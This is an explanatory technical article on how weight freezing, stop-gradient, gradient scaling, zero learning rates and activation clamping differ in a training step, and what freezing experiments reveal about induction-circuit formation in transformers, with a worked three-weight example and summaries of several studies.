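# Weight freezing, stop-gradient, gradient scaling and zero learning rate: how they differ and what each shows about circuit formation

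## How a training step works and where a component can be taken out of it

Weight freezing, stop-gradient, gradient scaling and a zero learning rate are four ways to keep part of a neural network out of training while the rest keeps learning. Engineers use them, for instance, to adapt a trained model to a new task at low cost. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the internal computations of neural networks, use them in experiments to find out how those computations develop during training.

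A circuit is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A component can be an attention head, a whole layer or a single weight matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph, in which the nodes are components or the features they represent and the edges are the information that flows between them. Circuit formation is the process by which training produces a circuit, including when and why the circuit forms.

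Researchers studying formation typically ask whether a circuit needs a particular component in order to form. They cannot answer this from the trained model alone. If deleting the component from the trained model (an ablation) breaks the behaviour, Barez and colleagues point out that this only shows the component is necessary at that checkpoint, the copy of the model saved at one moment of training. The component may have joined the circuit late, and something outside the final circuit may have mattered early on.

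*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) studied three language models with roughly one billion parameters each, searching every saved checkpoint separately for induction heads, a well-studied type of attention head. The induction function appeared early, after about 6 billion tokens of text in Pythia 1B and about 10 billion in OLMo 1B, but the heads that carried it out kept changing. The heads present at formation overlapped with the final ones by only about a third (heads in both sets divided by heads in either). Some of the dominant early heads lost the induction pattern altogether, so a list of the final heads omits some that were part of the circuit when it formed.

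Parameters outside a circuit can also affect whether a model learns it. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) trained small models in which several pairs of layers could form the induction circuit, varied the starting values of two parameters and recorded which circuit each model learned. The circuit across layers 1 and 3 seemed to benefit from a large starting value of a parameter outside it. The circuit across layers 1 and 2 seemed to require a large starting value of a different outside parameter. The paper tentatively suggests that this second parameter strengthens a third circuit, which suppresses the competing circuit across layers 1 and 3.

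When researchers intervene during training, "removing a component from training" can mean several things. In every training step, a component computes an output that other parts use, transmits a learning signal to earlier parts, and has its own weights updated. An experimenter can switch off any of these and leave the others running. For example, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer by nineteen numbers, called pseudo-parameters, and reports an experiment that confined training to the subspace spanned by three of them. The induction head still formed, and did so slightly sooner. The other sixteen numbers are zero in that subspace, so the experiment removed their contribution to the output as well as their ability to learn. Holding them constant at nonzero starting values would have removed only their ability to learn and tested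 a narrower claim.

### The training step in order

The order of operations is the same in nearly all current training programs. *A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the widely used training library PyTorch, goes through it with a small image classifier. The forward pass comes first. In it, the network computes a prediction from an input. Each component takes values from upstream (earlier in the forward computation), applies its weights to them and passes the result downstream (later in the computation). These intermediate results are called activations. They differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights, or parameters, stay constant during the pass. A loss function then compares the prediction with the target and expresses the error as a single number.

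The backward pass starts from the loss and works in the opposite direction, using the chain rule to calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in each value along the way. In PyTorch, `loss.backward()` does this and stores the derivative for each trainable weight in its `.grad` field. No weight has changed at this point.

Changing the weights is the job of the optimizer. In plain gradient descent it applies the rule

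new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Most optimizers in practical use process the gradient before they take the step. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient (the Adam moments) and computes its step from these. Multiplying the gradient by a constant before the optimizer sees it and multiplying the finished step by the same constant are therefore two different operations, even though they coincide in plain gradient descent.

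In PyTorch, the optimizer holds this state and updates the parameters from the gradients. The user can set its options, including the learning rate, separately for different groups of parameters. A component learning rate is a learning rate set in this way for one component alone.

The last component is weight decay, which pulls weights slightly towards zero at every step, either through an extra term in the gradient or a separate subtraction. The pull depends on the size of the weight, not on the prediction error.

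### Parameter gradients and activation gradients

The word "gradient" covers two quantities in the backward pass, and much of the confusion between the interventions comes from running them together. Take a component with input z, weight w and output v = f(z, w), and suppose that the backward pass has already arrived at the output, so that ∂L/∂v is known. The chain rule then gives two products:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂v · ∂v/∂w

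∂L/∂z = ∂L/∂v · ∂v/∂z

The parameter gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight, and the optimizer uses it to change that weight. An activation gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to an intermediate value. Both contain the factor ∂L/∂v, the activation gradient at the component's output v.

The backward pass does not use the parameter gradient to compute any other derivative, but the activation gradient ∂L/∂z is a factor in the gradient of every earlier weight that influenced the loss through this component. If z also feeds other parts of the network, the software adds the contributions from all these routes to get ∂L/∂z.

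The same argument applies to a real network, where z and v are vectors and ∂v/∂z is a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. At each component, the backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the transpose of that component's Jacobian.

PyTorch makes the same distinction. According to its *Autograd mechanics*, the library records the forward computation as a graph whose leaves include the weights, and only leaves marked as requiring a gradient accumulate one in `.grad`. PyTorch uses the gradients of intermediate values to compute the gradients of weights earlier in the network. After a backward pass, a researcher can therefore read the parameter gradients from the weights' `.grad` fields, but needs an extra step to see the activation gradients that produced them. PyTorch adds an operation to the backward graph if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient.

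### The residual stream and the induction circuit

Most experiments on circuit formation use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maintains a vector called the residual stream for each token position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the initial vector that represents it) and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

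A standard layer has two stages. Leaving out normalization, and writing h for the stream before the layer, Barez and colleagues give them as

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is a set of attention heads, which move information between token positions. MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately.

The plus signs have a consequence for training. If F is any component in such a layer, with h_next = h + F(h), the chain rule gives

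∂L/∂h = ∂L/∂h_next + Jᵀ · ∂L/∂h_next

where J is the Jacobian of F. The second term is the learning signal that passes back through the component. The first term goes around it. Upstream weights in a transformer hence receive a signal by at least two routes, and an intervention on F may affect one route and leave the other intact.

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and how well they match determines the attention pattern, a set of weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, then multiplies the result by another matrix and adds it to the stream. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that choosing which positions to take information from, which depends on the query and key matrices, is separable from choosing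 what to copy, which depends on the value and output matrices. An experimenter can therefore interfere with one half of a head and let the other half learn. The heads in a layer also work in parallel and add their outputs together, so it is reasonable to treat a single head as a component.

The best-studied circuit of this kind is the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a sequence that it has seen earlier in the same text. Given the tokens A B C A B, it predicts C. Two heads in different layers share the work:

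- The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, copies information from each token to the position after it. The position of C now also carries the information that B came before.
- The induction head, in the later layer, starts from the second B and searches for positions whose preceding token was also B. It finds C and copies it into the prediction.

Elhage and colleagues call this connection K-composition, because the previous-token head's output enters the induction head's keys. Among their small attention-only models, only those with at least two attention layers developed induction heads. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

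The order of the two heads matters for circuit formation. The previous-token head is upstream of the induction head, so part of its gradient flows back through the induction head's keys, and the rest arrives by other routes along the residual stream. Anyone who takes the induction head "out of training" has to decide what happens to the gradient that flows through it.

Researchers can also supply part of a circuit instead of withholding it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token head's contribution directly into the attention computation. One-layer models then developed an ability to learn from context that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Ablating a finished head could not have provided this evidence about formation. However, the experiment shows the effect of having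 the computation available from the start, and does not establish what the previous-token head contributes while it is still learning.

### A network with three weights

A transformer has too many weights for anyone to follow a training step by hand. The following network has three, and it keeps the one feature of the residual stream that matters here, a route around the component:

h = a·x

u = c·h

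y = b·u + h

L = ½(y − t)²

The input is x, the target is t and the prediction is y. The component under study is the weight c, with output u. The weight a is upstream of c, and the weight b is downstream. The h added in the third line is the bypass, which carries the upstream value to the prediction without going through c or b.

Let x = 1, a = 1, c = 0.5, b = −4 and t = 3. The forward pass gives h = 1, u = 0.5 and y = −4 × 0.5 + 1 = −1. The prediction is too low, with an error y − t of −4 and a loss of 8.

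The backward pass starts at the prediction and works its way upstream.

| Derivative | Type | Chain rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂L/∂y | activation gradient | y − t | −4 |
| ∂L/∂b | parameter gradient | ∂L/∂y · u = −4 × 0.5 | −2 |
| ∂L/∂u | activation gradient | ∂L/∂y · b = −4 × (−4) | 16 |
| ∂L/∂c | parameter gradient | ∂L/∂u · h = 16 × 1 | 16 |
| ∂L/∂h | activation gradient | ∂L/∂u · c + ∂L/∂y · 1 = 8 − 4 | 4 |
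| ∂L/∂a | parameter gradient | ∂L/∂h · x = 4 × 1 | 4 |

The ordinary parameter gradients are thus −2 for b, 16 for c and 4 for a. ∂L/∂u and ∂L/∂c are both 16 only because h happens to be 1. Backpropagation uses ∂L/∂u to compute gradients further upstream, whereas ∂L/∂c goes only to the optimizer.

In the row for h, the derivative is the sum of two contributions, 8 through the component and −4 through the bypass, because h reaches the prediction by both routes. Gradient descent using only the contribution through the component would lower a, because b is negative and a larger u therefore reduces a prediction that is already too low. Using only the bypass contribution would raise a, because h adds directly to the prediction. When all parts are training, the contribution through the component is larger, so the total is 4.

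Raising c from 0.5 to 0.51 moves the prediction to −1.04 and the loss from 8 to about 8.16. The increase is roughly 16 × 0.01, which matches c's gradient of 16. Because raising c increases the loss, gradient descent lowers it. With a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay, one ordinary step changes b from −4 to −3.98, c from 0.5 to 0.34 and a from 1 to 0.96. The prediction rises to about −0.34 and the loss falls to about 5.57.

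### Where each intervention acts

Clamping is the earliest intervention in a training step. It acts in the forward pass, forcing an activation or an attention pattern to a chosen value throughout training. For example, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed the pattern of one first-layer head so that it always put its full weight on the previous token, regardless of what its query and key matrices computed.

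Stop-gradient leaves the forward pass unchanged and sends zero gradient back through a chosen value. PyTorch does this with `detach`. According to *torch.Tensor.detach*, the returned tensor shares storage with the original but is outside the graph and never requires a gradient. Gradient scaling is a milder operation that multiplies a gradient by a constant before the optimizer uses it. The experimenter can scale the gradient at an activation during the backward pass or at the weights afterward.

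Freezing a component holds its weights constant while the component still computes and passes gradients upstream. PyTorch's tutorial describes frozen parameters as parameters that do not compute gradients, a definition that covers only the weights. The usual way to freeze a component in code is to call `requires_grad_(False)` on its parameters. Running the component inside a `torch.no_grad()` block instead removes all of it, including its activations, from the backward graph, because PyTorch treats every operation in the block as if none of its inputs required a gradient. A methods section that reports only "no gradients for this head" could refer to either command.

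A zero learning rate acts last in the training step. The backward pass computes the component's gradient as usual and the optimizer processes it, but the step size for this component is zero.

The table lists the interventions in the order they take effect within a step. In the last column, sg(·) is stop-gradient, k is a constant the experimenter chooses, and η_c is the learning rate of c.

| Intervention | Point of the training step | What the experimenter changes | In the three-weight network |
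|---|---|---|---|
| Clamping | Forward pass | The value of an activation or attention pattern | Sets u to a chosen number in place of c·h |
| Stop-gradient | Backward pass, at an activation | The activation gradient at one point, which becomes zero | Writes sg(u) for u in the third line, or sg(h) for h in the second |
| Gradient scaling at an activation | Backward pass, at an activation | The size of the activation gradient at one point | Replaces ∂L/∂u by k · ∂L/∂u |
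| Freezing | Parameter gradient and update of the component | Whether the component's weights can change | Holds c at 0.5 |
| Gradient scaling at the weights | Between backward pass and optimizer | The size of the component's parameter gradient | Replaces ∂L/∂c by k · ∂L/∂c |
| Zero learning rate | Update, after the optimizer has processed the gradient | The component's step size | Sets η_c = 0 |

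## Freezing weights while gradients still pass through

Freezing the component c in the three-weight network leaves the gradient of the upstream weight a at 4. Written out in full, that gradient is

∂L/∂a = (y − t) · (b·c + 1) · x = (−4) · (−4 × 0.5 + 1) · 1 = 4

The chain rule uses the current value of c, whether or not the optimizer will change it afterwards, so the gradient of b stays at −2. Freezing c only prevents the update of c.

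From the second step on the gradients do differ, because c has moved in one run and stayed put in the other. The second gradient of a is about 1.2 with c in training and about 3.9 with c frozen. Continuing both runs with plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01 until the error has practically vanished gives two different solutions:

| | a | b | c | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −4 | 0.5 | −1 |
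| All three weights train | about 1.1 | about −4.0 | about −0.4 | 3 |
| c frozen | about −2.2 | about −4.8 | 0.5 | 3 |

When all three weights train, c changes sign and a hardly moves, but when c is frozen, a changes sign instead. The upstream value h becomes negative, c halves it, and b turns the result into a contribution of about 5.2, which outweighs the −2.2 from the bypass. The upstream weight a has adapted to the frozen component. The prediction takes roughly thirty steps to rise above zero, compared with two when c trains.

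The second solution depends on c even though c never changed. Setting c to zero in the finished network changes the prediction from 3 to about −2.2. The gradient through c also determined the direction in which a moved, because it was the larger of the two contributions to a's gradient (8 against −4 at the start).

It is easy to miss in code that gradients still pass through a frozen layer. In the PyTorch forum thread *Understanding of requires_grad = False*, the user likethevegetable asked how a first layer can still learn when the second is frozen, since the chain rule needs the gradient at the second. Another user replied that the question mixed up the layer's weights, which `requires_grad=False` affects, with the intermediate result, which the chain rule needs.

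The backward pass stops at a frozen component if nothing before it is being trained. For example, if the embeddings and the first six layers are all frozen, PyTorch ends the backward pass at the seventh layer, which doesn't affect what the model learns.

Changes elsewhere in the network also reach a frozen component in the forward direction. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning pretrained models, compares two architectures in this respect. In a convolutional network, an engineer can cut the connections that lead from trainable units into frozen ones, which shields the frozen units from changes elsewhere. In a transformer the shared residual stream remains, and it carries changes into frozen neurons even if attention is frozen too. A frozen transformer component is therefore a fixed function of an input that keeps changing. (This assumes that its weights really do stay constant,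 which some optimizer settings do not guarantee.)

### The value at which a component is frozen

An experimenter who freezes a component also chooses the value it is frozen at. The table below shows the first training step again for four values of c, with everything else unchanged.

| Frozen value of c | Prediction | Signal to a through c | Signal to a through the bypass | Gradient of a | Gradient of b |
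|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (starting value) | −1 | 8 | −4 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 (identity) | −3 | 24 | −6 | 18 | −6 |
| −0.4 (roughly the trained value) | 2.6 | −0.64 | −0.4 | −1.04 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Gradient descent lowers *a* in the first two rows and raises it in the other two. Even the signal through the bypass varies, because *c* affects the prediction and therefore the error.

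A component frozen at zero passes no signal forward and no gradient back. Its output u is zero, so the downstream weight b gets no gradient and never changes. The upstream weight a learns only through the bypass and rises to 3, where the prediction is correct. An experimenter who sees only the final loss would correctly conclude that the network can succeed without training c, but in this run the network also made no use of c's computation or of b.

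In a real component, c is a matrix. The identity matrix passes the signal on unchanged, a random matrix mixes its coordinates, and a trained matrix can amplify some directions and suppress others. In attention heads, it also matters which matrix is zero. If the value or output matrix is zero, the head adds nothing to the residual stream and sends no gradient upstream. If only the query and key matrices are zero, all positions get the same score, and the head averages the values of all the positions it can attend to. It still transmits information and gradients, but it can't select which positions to draw from.

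*Not all parameters are born equal* (Bogoychev, 2020) gave an early measure of how much the frozen value matters, using machine translation. Bogoychev trained a transformer with 213 million parameters on one million pairs of Turkish and English sentences. He divided the parameters into three groups: the embeddings (including the output layer, which shares their weights), the attention layers and the feed-forward layers (MLPs). He froze one or two groups at their random initial values and trained the rest. He scored the results with BLEU, which measures the overlap between a model's translation and a human one, with higher scores being better.

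The fully trained model reached 24.3. Freezing attention at random values reduced this by 2.0 points to 22.3, and freezing it at diagonal matrices with ones on the diagonal reduced it by 4.9 points to 19.4. Bogoychev observes that with diagonal matrices each head attends to only a single token, and he concludes that the other layers had learned to use the random transformations. Freezing the feed-forward layers gave similar scores with random matrices (23.2) and diagonal ones (22.9). The residual connection carries information around these layers in either case.

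The gap between pretrained and random weights can be much larger than this. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compares six frozen layers from the language model Gemma 4 31B with six frozen random layers of the same width and number of heads. On one task, which seems from its name to be predicting a simple cellular automaton, the training loss with random layers stayed at 0.693 for all 50,000 steps, the same as assigning equal probability to both values of each bit. On copying and addition, the random layers allowed some learning, but less than the pretrained ones. The comparison used only two random seeds, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, failure with random frozen layers does not prove that frozen layers cannot support a task.

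### When another component can do the same work

Bogoychev's main experiment froze the groups singly and in pairs, always at random values:

| Frozen groups | BLEU | Epochs to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 19 |
| Embeddings | 22.6 | 26 |
| Attention | 22.3 | 23 |
| Feed-forward | 23.2 | 26 |
| Embeddings and feed-forward | 21.5 | 36 |
| Embeddings and attention | 20.8 | 37 |
| Attention and feed-forward | 4.4 | 25 |

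Freezing any single group lowers the score only slightly, by 2.0 points for attention and 1.1 for the feed-forward layers. If the two losses added up, freezing both would leave a score of about 21.2, but the actual score was 4.4. The obvious explanation, which Bogoychev also gives, is that each group can learn most of what the other would have learned. The small losses in the single-group rows are therefore evidence of compensation, not a measure of how much each group contributes in an ordinary run.

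In a follow-up experiment that supports this, Bogoychev froze the feed-forward layers and trained only part of the attention. The scores ranged from 10.3 (self-attention only) to 19.8 (all attention in the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation), all below the 22.3 that the model reached when all attention was frozen and the feed-forward layers were trained. Freezing part of the attention did more damage than freezing all of it, because the feed-forward layers that might have compensated were frozen too.

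Compensation also depended on model size and task. In a smaller transformer with 62.6 million parameters, freezing attention reduced performance by 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 in the larger one. In a language model, training the embeddings mattered most. Freezing them raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 37.4 to 118.4, while freezing attention raised it to 47.5. A claim such as "the embeddings need not be trained" is therefore specific to a task and model.

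The study is limited as evidence on circuits because it reports one score for each configuration and measures only translation quality or perplexity. Bogoychev did not examine which heads formed, so models with similar scores may have used quite different circuits.

*A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) did look at the mechanism, for a much smaller task. The paper is mainly a mathematical analysis of a simplified attention layer, in which the amount of training data determines whether attending by position or by token identity gives the lower loss. The freezing experiment is in an appendix and uses a small ordinary transformer with one attention layer and one hidden layer. The task is to count how often each token in a sequence of 15 occurs and output that count at each position. For the shorter sequence A B B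 C A B, the correct output is 2 3 3 1 2 3.

Cui and colleagues split each embedding vector into two halves, one for token identity and one for position, by freezing the remaining entries at zero. They also froze most of the query and key matrices at zero, so that attention could compare only positions in one version of the model and only token identities in the other. Both versions reached a test accuracy above 99.8%, averaged over ten runs, but they counted in different ways. In the identity version, identical tokens attended more strongly to each other. In the position version, the attention pattern was almost the same for every input, and the next layer learned to do the counting.

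The model compensated through the value matrix, which was not restricted, so information about token identity still reached the later layer and the token embeddings still received gradients by that route. Training both versions revealed two solutions to the same task. If the researchers had trained only the position version, they might have concluded that comparing tokens by identity plays no part in counting.

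They also tested whether the solutions survive without the restriction by adding a little random noise to all the weights, removing the freezing and training each model for another 100 epochs. The noise was needed because when a query weight and the matching key weight are both zero, each gives the other a gradient of zero, so neither can move. During this extra training the weights moved by a distance of 0.61 in the position version and 0.46 in the identity version, compared with about 160 in the original training, and the attention patterns stayed qualitatively the same. Both solutions are therefore stable in the unrestricted model, but the test doesn't show which one an unrestricted model would find from an ordinary random start.

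### Inputs that adapt to frozen queries and keys

An attention pattern can change substantially while the weights that compute it stay fixed. Leaving aside the adjustment for token position, the score that determines how strongly position i attends to position j is

s_ij = h_iᵀ · M · h_j / √d, where M = W_Qᵀ · W_K

Here h_i and h_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices, and d is the length of the query and key vectors. Freezing W_Q and W_K fixes M. The vectors h_i and h_j still depend on the embeddings and earlier layers, and these receive a gradient through the frozen matrices. For a single score, the contribution to the gradient at h_i is

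∂L/∂s_ij · M · h_j / √d

which is generally not zero when M is random. The rest of the network can thus learn to produce vectors for which a random M gives useful scores, just as a learned to suit c.

Dong, Noci and colleagues ran the most direct test of this for induction heads in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025). They trained four versions of a transformer based on the Llama architecture: one with nothing frozen, one with all query and key matrices frozen at random values, one with all MLPs frozen, and one with each layer's attention pattern replaced by a fixed random mixing matrix that ignores the input. Two of the tasks normally require induction heads. In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs and has to return the value for one of the keys. In the k-hop task, it has to apply the induction rule several times in a row.

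| Task | Everything trains | Queries and keys frozen | MLPs frozen | Fixed random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop (accuracy) | 99.99% | 96.73% | 99.89% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval (accuracy) | 100% | 97.01% | 100% | 11.24% |
| Wikitext-103 (log perplexity, lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | not reported | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu (log perplexity, lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | not reported | 4.08 |

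Dong and colleagues conclude that induction heads can form without trainable query and key weights. The accuracies make this plausible, since the model with a fixed random pattern failed at retrieval and the one with frozen queries and keys did not. The only direct evidence for the heads is one attention map from a two-layer model, in which a first-layer head attends to the previous token and a second-layer head attends to the token to be retrieved. The paper does not report ablating these heads to test whether the answer depends on them.

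*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* applied a stricter test. After training, the researchers rebuilt three reduced versions of the model, each containing only one of the candidate induction circuits, and took the one with the lowest loss to be the circuit in use. The experiment also reversed the setup with frozen queries and keys, holding the value and output matrices fixed and training the query and key side. However, the researchers chose the model's width and fixed representations so that all three candidate circuits would fit exactly. Dong and colleagues used random matrices that were not chosen this way, so their result is more surprising.

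The trainable parts could compensate for random queries and keys in several ways. The previous-token head's value matrix can learn to copy the preceding token in a form that the induction head's frozen key matrix turns into a match. The embeddings can adapt in a similar way. Training can also strengthen the values of whichever random heads have useful patterns and weaken the rest. These models also rotate every query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so even a frozen head's attention can differ between neighbouring and distant tokens. The study did not measure how much each of these contributed.

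Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with frozen random queries and keys can, given enough heads, approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded domain to any desired accuracy. A function is causal if its output at each position depends only on the inputs at that position and earlier ones. In the proof, the random heads provide fixed features that the trainable parts combine. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

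With frozen queries and keys, accuracy on the retrieval task fell sooner than in the fully trained model as the number of pairs grew. Perplexity in language modelling was also higher, by about a third on Wikitext-103 and about 12% on Fineweb-edu, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. The paper calls these results close, but it reports them on a logarithmic scale, where the Wikitext-103 difference is 0.29.

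Freezing weights also removes capacity. In the same study's test of memorizing random associations, the fully trained model recalled 100%, the model with frozen queries and keys 69%, and the model with frozen MLPs only 19%. Dong and colleagues infer that MLPs do most of the memorizing. But freezing the MLPs halved the number of trainable parameters, from about 790,000 to 395,000, whereas freezing the queries and keys removed only 66,000. The paper corrects for this by dividing the amount stored by the number of trainable parameters. This gives 2.98 bits per parameter for the fully trained model, 2.25 with frozen queries and keys, and 1.13 with frozen MLPs. The ranking stays the same, though the first figure is a minimum because the fully trained model had memorized every association.

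### Freezing attention partway through training

All these experiments froze the component from the start. Freezing it later tests whether what it has learned so far is enough for the rest of the network to learn something new. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used this design to study why transformers get faster at memorizing as they train. Their models learned random sequences of 100 binary digits, which contain no pattern. When the researchers replaced the whole training set with new random sequences halfway through, the models memorized the new set faster than they had the first.

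To find out what attention contributes, they copied one-layer models every 50 training steps. In each copy, they froze the attention weights and trained only the MLP, for up to 1,000 steps, on sequences the model had never seen. Copies made later in training learned the new sequences better, especially in the larger models. The researchers also trained a simple linear classifier to identify a sequence from the attention layer's output. The more accurate the classifier was, the better the corresponding copy learned.

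This experiment left much less room for compensation than the other three studies. The model has one layer, the MLP comes after attention, and everything before the MLP was frozen, so the attention layer's output for a given sequence was exactly the same before and after the copy learned. Only the MLP could adapt, which makes the experiment a clean test of whether the existing attention output is sufficient for new learning.

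The experiment is a weaker test of whether attention caused the improvement over time. Each copy inherited the MLP weights along with the attention weights, so later copies also started with a more trained MLP. The correlation with the linear classifier suggests that attention was responsible, but both could have improved at the same time for separate reasons. A copy that combined the trained attention with a freshly initialized MLP would distinguish between the two explanations.

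As a control, Nguyen and colleagues trained models with attention weights frozen at a different value, zero. These models failed to learn the training sequences, and copies made from them showed little or no improvement on new sequences, however long the original had trained. The paper describes the heads as providing no position-specific information, which could mean either that they output nothing or that they average all positions equally. In either case, the MLP could not make up for the missing information.

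The MLP could therefore learn new sequences with no further change to the attention weights, though it still needed the information that attention supplied. If a network learns while a component is frozen, that supports only the claim that the component's weights need not change from the values the experimenter chose. The rest of the network may still depend on what the component computes, as the MLP did here, or on the gradient that passes back through it, as the weight a did in the three-weight network.

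## Fixing weights compared with fixing what the component computes

Most of the freezing experiments so far held a component at random values. A researcher may instead want to know how the rest of a network would develop if one component already worked. The obvious method is to copy that component's weights from a trained network and freeze them. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* tried this with the induction circuit, and the result depended on which trained network the weights came from.

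The networks were transformers with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give that character's label. If letters stand for characters and digits for labels, the correct answer to A 0 B 1 A is 0. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network had to look them up in the sequence instead of memorizing them. The standard setup had 50 characters and five labels. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32 sequences.

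In an ordinary run, the network soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, reaching about 50% accuracy, and then plateaued. Later, the loss fell suddenly (a phase change), induction heads appeared in the second layer, and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The experiments were meant to explain the plateau and the sudden fall.

### Trained weights from three seeds

The researchers trained three networks from different random seeds (5, 6 and 7), which determine the starting weights. All three learned the induction circuit and had several previous-token heads in the first layer. The researchers then trained a new network from seed 5, but fixed everything up to the end of the first layer at the final weights of one of the three trained networks, so only the second layer could learn.

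With the first layer from seed 5, learning was much faster than with the first layer from seed 6 or 7. All three first layers could attend to the previous token and copy it, so the difference probably lies in where they write the result. The residual stream is a vector with 64 coordinates in these networks, and a head can write its output in any direction. If R is a rotation and W is a matrix in the second layer that reads from the stream, then, leaving out normalization,

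(W · Rᵀ) · (R · h) = W · h

A network that stores everything in rotated form works equally well if its second layer also reads it in rotated form. The first layer from seed 5 had trained alongside a second layer with the same starting weights as the new one, so it had probably learned to write information where those weights could read it.

The three-weight network has a simple version of this problem. Its prediction depends on b and c only through their product, so changing the sign of both makes no difference. A network that starts at b = 4 and c = −0.5 trains just like the original and ends with c at about 0.4 instead of −0.4. In the original network, where b starts at −4, freezing c at −0.4 gave a first prediction close to the target. Freezing c at 0.4 gives a first prediction of −0.6, even though 0.4 also comes from a network that solves the task.

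Every new network in the seed experiment started from seed 5, so the experiment can't rule out that the first layer from seed 5 was simply better than the other two. Training new networks from seeds 6 and 7 with each of the three first layers would settle this. Either way, a researcher who had used only one trained network could have drawn quite different conclusions about how much a finished first layer helps, depending on which one they used.

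### Fixing the activation instead

The researchers decided that fixed weights were a poor way to supply a computation, and clamped activations instead. Clamping also changes the gradients. In the three-weight network, clamping u at 0.5 and freezing c at 0.5 both give a first prediction of −1. But under the clamp, u no longer depends on h, so the upstream weight a gets only the gradient from the bypass, which is −4. With c frozen, its gradient is 4. If training continues until the error is gone, a rises to 4.2 under the clamp but falls to about −2.2 with c frozen.

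Clamping u would not have solved the sign problem, because the effect of u depends on the sign of b. The clamps in the induction experiments avoid this problem by acting on quantities that mean the same thing in every network. Attention patterns are defined over token positions, regardless of how the network has arranged its residual stream, and each output score corresponds to a particular label.

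When an experimenter clamps a head's attention pattern, the head's query and key matrices get no gradient, and neither does anything upstream that affects the loss only through them. The value and output matrices keep updating. The clamped pattern can still vary with the input. For example, a perfect induction pattern points to a different position depending on the last character.

### Clamping one operation at a time

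The researchers divided the induction circuit into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position's residual stream.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the stream (routing).
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label it finds to the output.

They studied these steps with a single induction head, Head 3 of the second layer, and used four clamps, alone or in combination.

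The previous-token clamp supplies only step 1, in one first-layer head.

The Layer 1 clamp supplies the first two steps and takes two forward passes. In the first pass, for the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the second layer receives the embeddings of A A 0 B A, as if perfect previous-token heads had already moved each token one position along. The first token stays the same because it has no predecessor, and the last stays the same because it is the query. The program stores the resulting attention patterns. In the second pass, the second layer uses these patterns but takes its values from the original sequence.

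The match clamp fixes the induction head's attention pattern so that all its attention goes to the correct label. The network then only has to learn to read that label and copy it to the output.

The copy clamp does the reverse. It uses the head's attention scores for the two labels in the sequence as the network's output scores for those labels, and rules out all other labels. As soon as the head attends to the right label, the network gives the right answer.

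| Clamped | Still to be learned | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| Previous-token pattern | Steps 2 to 5 | Phase change with a similar profile |
| Layer 1 | Routing, matching and copying | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 sequences |
| Copy | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 sequences |
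| Layer 1 and copy | Matching, with its routing | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| Match | Copying, with its routing | Smooth exponential |

The paper gives these durations in "iterations", but a standard run covered about a million sequences in batches of 32, or roughly 31,000 updates, so the unit must be sequences.

The researchers concluded from these curves that three interacting subcircuits determine the phase change: attending and copying in the first layer, matching queries to keys in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on the first two and often treated the third as easy.

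Clamping several first-layer heads to the previous-token pattern made little difference, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. The researchers suspect that some first-layer heads help with copying, and their ablations of the trained network support this. When they removed the five heads that do not attend to the previous token, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns fixed, accuracy fell to 34.27%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left it at 99.85%. Clamping all eight heads therefore supplies the previous-token pattern but probably prevents some of them from helping with copying.

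### Why interacting parts produce a plateau

A small mathematical model motivated the experiments. It has three vectors, here called p, q and r, which have to reproduce the product of three target vectors (marked with a star):

L = ½ Σ (p*ᵢ q*ⱼ r*ₖ − pᵢ qⱼ rₖ)²

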